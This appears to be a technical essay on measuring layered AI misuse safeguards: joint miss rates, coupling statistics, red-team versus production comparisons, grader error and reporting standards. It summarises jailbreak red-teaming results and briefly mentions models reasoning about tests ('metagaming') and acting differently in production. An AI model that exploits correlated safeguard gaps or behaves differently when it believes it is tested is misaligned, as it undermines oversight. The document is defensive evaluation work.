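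RBC-Ukraine's *AI Can Hack the System From Within* (in Russian) reports that two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, tested OpenAI's expanded safety systems for three weeks and found several weaknesses. Neither a list of weaknesses nor a bounty file of successful attacks gives a miss rate.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* compares models' own behaviour in tests and in production. It reports that models with a high rate of "metagaming", which involves reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production, so rankings were more consistent than rates, as they were across FAR.AI's two sets of attacks.

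### Published figures and the missing ones

For harmful requests from users, three of these disclosures provide the following:

| Quantity needed | *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Anthropic on its first classifiers | Timm and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production requests refused | 0.05% of all requests | 0.38 points more refusals | Outside the test |
| Harmful production requests that passed every layer | **Missing** | **Missing** | Outside the test |
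| Each layer's miss rate on the same attacks | Partly, as attack success for single classifiers | 86% for the model, **missing** for the classifiers | **Missing** |
| Share of attacks that several layers all missed | **Missing**, rank correlation only | 4.4% for model and classifiers | **Missing** |
| Success of attacks on the whole stack | 1 vulnerability in 198,000 queries | 1 universal jailbreak in a bounty | 0 to 77% of attacks universal, depending on model and attack type |
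| Results against adaptive attackers | Yes | Yes | **Missing**, fixed attacks only |

Anthropic could probably fill one of these gaps from data it already has. It ran the probe and the classifiers on the same 7,000 exchanges, so it could publish how many harmful responses were missed by only the probe, only the classifier, or both. Filling the production gap requires new labels, including for a random sample of requests that no classifier flagged.

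## Comparing and combining the two rates

Suppose a developer has measured two joint pass-through rates for one stack, 0.1% for incidental misuse in production and 5% for red-team attacks. The red-team rate may be 50 times the production rate because attackers are better at getting past each layer, or because they find requests on which the layers fail together. The people who produced the two figures may also have counted different things.

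### What has to match

Chouldechova and colleagues compare this last problem to a drug trial that reports three-year survival for the old treatment and two-year survival for the new one. Adding patients wouldn't make that comparison meaningful. Production and red-team data are supposed to differ in the requests and the people behind them, but both rates should use the same harm definition, stack version, thresholds, unit of counting and grader.

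Red-team and production data can easily rely on different definitions of harm, because red-teamers often work from a list of forbidden questions while production reviewers apply a usage policy. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a public set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts based on usage policies. Of the ten about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two clearly acceptable. A stack that answers the two acceptable prompts has made no error, but a red team using the list would record two joint misses.

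If the two rates are measured on different versions of the safeguard stack, a difference between versions can look like a difference between attackers and ordinary users. In Yang's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was a much stricter judge than Sonnet 5. It missed far fewer harmful actions but raised false alarms on 76 of 379 acceptable ones, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5. Reporting false alarms alongside misses makes a version mismatch easier to notice.

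Thresholds should have the same numerical value in both measurements, even if the false-alarm rates then differ, because adjusting them to make those rates match would create a different stack. Alotaibi and Ahmed set one probe's threshold to block 1% of general instructions, and it blocked 26% of the harmless prompts in their benchmark.

The unit of counting can change a result more than the safeguards do. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a comparison where one jailbreak method succeeded on 31% of goals and another on 89%. The first method had one response per goal, while the second had 392 and counted as a success if any one of them worked. They also sent undisguised prompts to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, and 83% of the prompts succeeded at least once. A red-team rate per goal is therefore not comparable with a production rate per request.

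The grader can distort the comparison even if its error rates are the same on both sources. Suppose it recognises every joint miss but wrongly counts 0.1% of the other harmful requests as misses. The incidental rate doubles to 0.2%, while the attack rate barely moves, to 5.1%, so the 50-fold rise looks like a 25-fold one. Error rates that differ between the two sources also distort the comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and a judge correctly labels 80% of the responses from each. Because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%. They recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each system and attack method, and the same applies to production and red-team data.

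### Splitting the difference

If the two measurements match, the developer can work out how much of the rise comes from weaker layers and how much from a change in their overlap. With $C$ as the coupling ratio,

$$\ln P = \ln p_A + \ln p_B + \ln C$$

Any change in the logarithm of the joint rate is therefore the sum of three changes, with nothing left over. Suppose each layer misses 2% of incidental misuse and 20% of attacks:

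| | Incidental misuse | Attacks | Attacks relative to incidental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A's miss rate | 2% | 20% | × 10 |
| Layer B's miss rate | 2% | 20% | × 10 |
| Coupling ratio | 2.5 | 1.25 | × 0.5 |
| Joint rate | 0.1% | 5% | × 50 |
| Phi | 0.03 | 0.06 | × 2 |

The higher miss rates alone would have raised the joint rate 100-fold, and the lower coupling ratio halved that increase. Removing all dependence between the layers under attack would only reduce the joint rate from 5% to 4%. Halving each layer's miss rate at the same coupling ratio would reduce it to 1.25%, so this developer should work on the individual layers first.

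Phi doubles although the coupling ratio falls by half, because the two statistics measure the overlap against different standards. The coupling ratio compares the joint rate with the rate expected under independence. When the layers have equal miss rates, phi is the fraction of the distance from independence to complete overlap. For incidental misuse, that distance runs from 0.04% to 2%, and 0.1% is about 3% of the way along. For attacks it runs from 4% to 20%, and 5% is about 6% of the way. The earlier formula for equal miss rates, solved for phi, gives the same result:

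$$\varphi = (C-1)\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The excess $C-1$ falls to a sixth of its former value, but the fraction multiplying it rises about twelvefold. Saying that dependence "went up" or "went down" under attack therefore means little without specifying the statistic.

This also makes it risky to measure dependence on production traffic and apply it to attacks. In the example, a developer who knew both layers' miss rates under attack, but not their joint rate, could get very different predictions depending on which production statistic they assumed would stay the same:

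| Statistic kept at its production value | Predicted joint rate under attack |
|---|---|
| Conditional miss rate, 5% | 1% |
| Phi, 0.03 | 4.5% |
| Equivalent layers, 1.77 | 5.8% |
| Odds ratio, 2.7 | 6.9% |
| Coupling ratio, 2.5 | 10% |

All five statistics come from the same production data. Phi is closest to the true 5%, but only because of the numbers in this example.

The split is also uncertain when joint misses are few. With 10 joint misses among 10,000 harmful production requests and 50 among 1,000 attack attempts, the joint miss rate is 50 times higher under attack, but the 95% interval runs from about 25 to 98. The coupling ratio under attack could be between 0.27 and 0.94 times its production value. These intervals treat requests as independent, so repeated attempts by the same people would widen them.

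### Adding up the misses

To estimate how many harmful requests will get through, the developer can combine the joint rates by threat type. If a share $w$ of $N$ harmful requests is adversarial, and the joint rates are $P_0$ for incidental misuse and $P_1$ for attacks, the expected number of misses is

$$M = N\left[(1-w)P_0 + wP_1\right]$$

For a million harmful requests:

| Adversarial share | Incidental misses | Adversarial misses | Total | Total weighted by severity |
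|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 999 | 50 | 1,049 | 1,999 |
| 1% | 990 | 500 | 1,490 | 10,990 |
| 5% | 950 | 2,500 | 3,450 | 50,950 |

Averaging the joint rates themselves is important because pooling creates a correlation between the layers' misses. A developer who instead averaged each layer's miss rates and then multiplied the averages would leave out this correlation and predict only 475 misses at an adversarial share of 1%.

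The last column weights an adversarial miss as 20 times as harmful as an incidental one, since someone who works hard to get past safeguards may have a more serious purpose. The number 20 is invented, but some weight is hard to avoid, because an unweighted sum treats all misses as equally harmful. With this weight, adversarial requests cause half of the expected harm even when they make up only one in 1,000 harmful requests.

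The adversarial share can matter more than the sampling error in either joint rate. The next table starts from a share of 1% and changes one input at a time. The ranges for the joint rates are 95% intervals from the counts above (10 in 10,000 and 50 in 1,000).

| Input | Range | Expected misses | Weighted by severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rate for incidental misuse | 0.05% to 0.18% | 980 to 2,320 | 10,500 to 11,800 |
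| Joint rate for attacks | 3.7% to 6.5% | 1,360 to 1,640 | 8,500 to 14,100 |
| Adversarial share | 0.1% to 5% | 1,050 to 3,450 | 2,000 to 51,000 |

Ten times as many red-team attempts would narrow the range in the second row and leave the third row unchanged. This developer would learn more by finding out what share of harmful production requests come from people trying to evade the safeguards. That share is hard to measure because the most successful of these people trigger no flags. If the developer can't estimate it more precisely, reporting the total for several possible shares is more honest than choosing one.

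### What dependence estimates are for

Researchers disagree about what a developer should do with a phi or a coupling ratio. Alotaibi and Ahmed put most weight on attacking the assembled stack. They argue that evaluating only a stack's parts does not measure its robustness, and that an estimate combined from the parts is a best case. They would still test single layers, because such tests take few resources and show which layers do anything. But they found phi of little use in choosing between layers, because no pair's phi differed clearly from that of repeated attacks on the undefended model. They also cite Kuncheva and Whitaker's work on combined classifiers, in which measures of diversity tracked the combination's accuracy only imperfectly.

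A developer choosing three layers from ten candidates has 120 possible stacks, ignoring order, and testing each assembled stack with an adaptive attack would take a lot of work. Running all ten layers once on the same requests gives a joint miss count for each of the 120 stacks, provided that no layer changes what the others receive. These counts don't cover an attacker who adapts to the chosen stack, but they can narrow the 120 stacks to a few worth attacking.

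Yang recommends using phi and the number of equivalent layers to choose what to combine, then measuring the finished stack. He credits this procedure to the earlier version of Alotaibi and Ahmed's paper. In the current version, they keep the second step but doubt the first.

Yang's results conflict less with Alotaibi and Ahmed's than they appear to. Yang compared rules with model judges, which are very different mechanisms, whereas Alotaibi and Ahmed tried to rank layers that mostly had little effect on the attack. Phi may be good enough to separate kinds of layer but too noisy to rank similar ones. If Yang is right, a weak judge added to three other judges would catch almost nothing new. This could be tested, but Yang had no such judge available.

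Neither statistic predicts resistance to attack, as Yang warns. Even without an attacker, the number of extra harmful requests a candidate layer catches is a more direct reason to choose it than a low phi.

The measured dependence can also be used in a quantitative risk model. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success per attempt and the damage from a success. In the example, 20 attackers who make 500 attempts each would send 10,000 adversarial requests, which is 1% of the million, and 500 would get through. Clymer and colleagues similarly use the time testers need to defeat the safeguards to estimate how many would-be attackers the effort would deter. They then subtract the risk that would exist without the AI system. Such models give a figure that a company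 or regulator can compare with a limit, and they show which input contributes most to the uncertainty.

A model that assumes safeguards fail independently can be wrong by several orders of magnitude. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calculates that if ten independent safety techniques each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If a single cause defeated all ten in one case out of 1,000, that figure would be ten million times too low.

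Risk modellers can represent dependence between the steps of an attack. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), experts estimate the chance that each step succeeds given that the previous one did, which is how conditional miss rates work in a stack. Murray and colleagues also describe adding a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, that affects several steps. However, they don't model how the number of attackers changes with the chance of success, which matters for safeguards. If a better stack halved the joint rate to 2.5%, the 20 attackers would get 250 requests through instead of 500. If half of the attackers also gave up, 125 requests would get through.

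Inputs from different sources can contradict one another. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives an illustrative example of a caregiving robot that is safe only if all three of its layers work, so overlapping failures make it safer. The layers work 95%, 90% and 92% of the time. Multiplying these rates gives a 78.7% chance that all three work, adding a 2% joint failure rate for every pair gives 83%, and a chain of conditional success rates gives 85.7%. But the first two layers' success rates and their 2% joint failure rate imply that the second layer works 91.6% of the time when the first does, whereas the chain uses 94%, so the last two calculations can't describe the same robot. A developer could make this mistake with real data by taking miss rates from one test and phi from another.

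Murray and colleagues avoid splitting a step into parts when they have data on its outcome but not on the mechanisms inside it. The same rule would settle much of the dispute about safeguards. If the developer has attacked the assembled stack, they can enter its joint failure rate into the risk model as one number, without estimating phi. Dependence estimates are most useful for stacks that nobody has built or attacked yet.

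### Assuming the worst only for attackers

Many developers will have some production data on how their layers fail together but no results from an adaptive attack on the whole stack. They could use the measured joint rate for incidental misuse and assume complete overlap for attacks, so that the stack stops only what its best layer stops. In the example, this assumption raises the joint failure rate under attack from 5% to 20%. At an adversarial share of 1%, expected misses rise from 1,490 to 2,990.

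The case for treating the two rates differently is that attackers search for requests that every layer misses, while people who aren't trying to evade the safeguards don't. A better attacker may find more of these requests, so Alotaibi and Ahmed advise treating diversity measured with a weak attacker as an upper bound. For incidental misuse, the overlap between the layers' misses can change as the traffic changes, but not because users have studied the safeguards. Assuming complete overlap there too would raise the joint rate for incidental misuse from 0.1% to 2%, or 19,800 misses, and make it look like the main problem, contrary to the data.

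Under the assumption of complete overlap, adding a second layer lowers the estimated joint miss rate only if that layer is better than the first. A developer who relied on this assumption permanently would have little reason to add backups. The estimate also isn't a true worst case, because the best layer's miss rate comes from a particular attacker, and another may do much better, as Alotaibi and Ahmed found with their guard model. Complete overlap is therefore a sensible placeholder until the developer has attacked the assembled stack with several methods. The upper limit from those attacks should then replace it.

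### What a report should state

Chouldechova and colleagues point out that mistakes in a comparison are often impossible to correct afterwards unless the experimenters kept very detailed records. A useful report would contain at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
|---|---|
| Harm | The labelling policy, with separate results for incidental misuse and attacks |
| Stack | Versions requested and served, order, thresholds, dates and false-alarm rate |
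| Verdicts | The number of harmful requests with each combination of misses and stops, with and without sampling weights |
| Unit | The numbers of attempts, goals and people |
| Referrals | Results with referrals to a human counted as stops, and again as misses |
| Grader | Error rates for each source, and the number of responses it refused to judge |
| Attacker | Access, feedback and budget, and success on the same prompts with no safeguards |
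| Uncertainty | An interval for each joint rate, and the number of attempts if none succeeded |
| Combined total | The assumed adversarial shares and severity weights |

The verdict counts are the most valuable item because readers can calculate every statistic for the stack from them. Publishing them doesn't have to reveal how to attack the stack. Yang published every layer's verdict on all 1,119 actions but withheld the text of the actions, since the dangerous ones are written as attacks.

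### When to measure again

A change to the stack or its traffic can make one of the two rates out of date without affecting the other, so the developer doesn't always have to repeat everything:

| Change | Incidental misuse | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| New threshold | Recalculate from stored shadow scores | Attack the new stack |
| New model or classifier version | Run it on a recent labelled sample | Attack the new stack |
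| New order of layers | Repeat if a layer alters what later ones receive | Attack the new stack |
| New attack method | Search recent traffic for it | Try it on the current stack |
| Different adversarial share | Keep the rate and recalculate the total | Keep the rate and recalculate the total |

Replaying old attacks isn't enough after a threshold change, because the attackers developed those prompts against the old threshold. A change in the served version recorded in the log should trigger a new version, since Yang's case shows that a model can change without an announcement or visible refusal.

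A developer should also watch for unplanned changes. Suppose regular reviews find 10 joint misses in a typical month, and the developer re-measures whenever they find 18 or more. If misses are independent, the count would reach 18 by chance in about 1.4% of months. If the true rate doubled, the rule would have about a 70% chance of detecting the change in the first month. One persistent user could cause 18 joint misses alone, so the developer should also count the distinct people involved.
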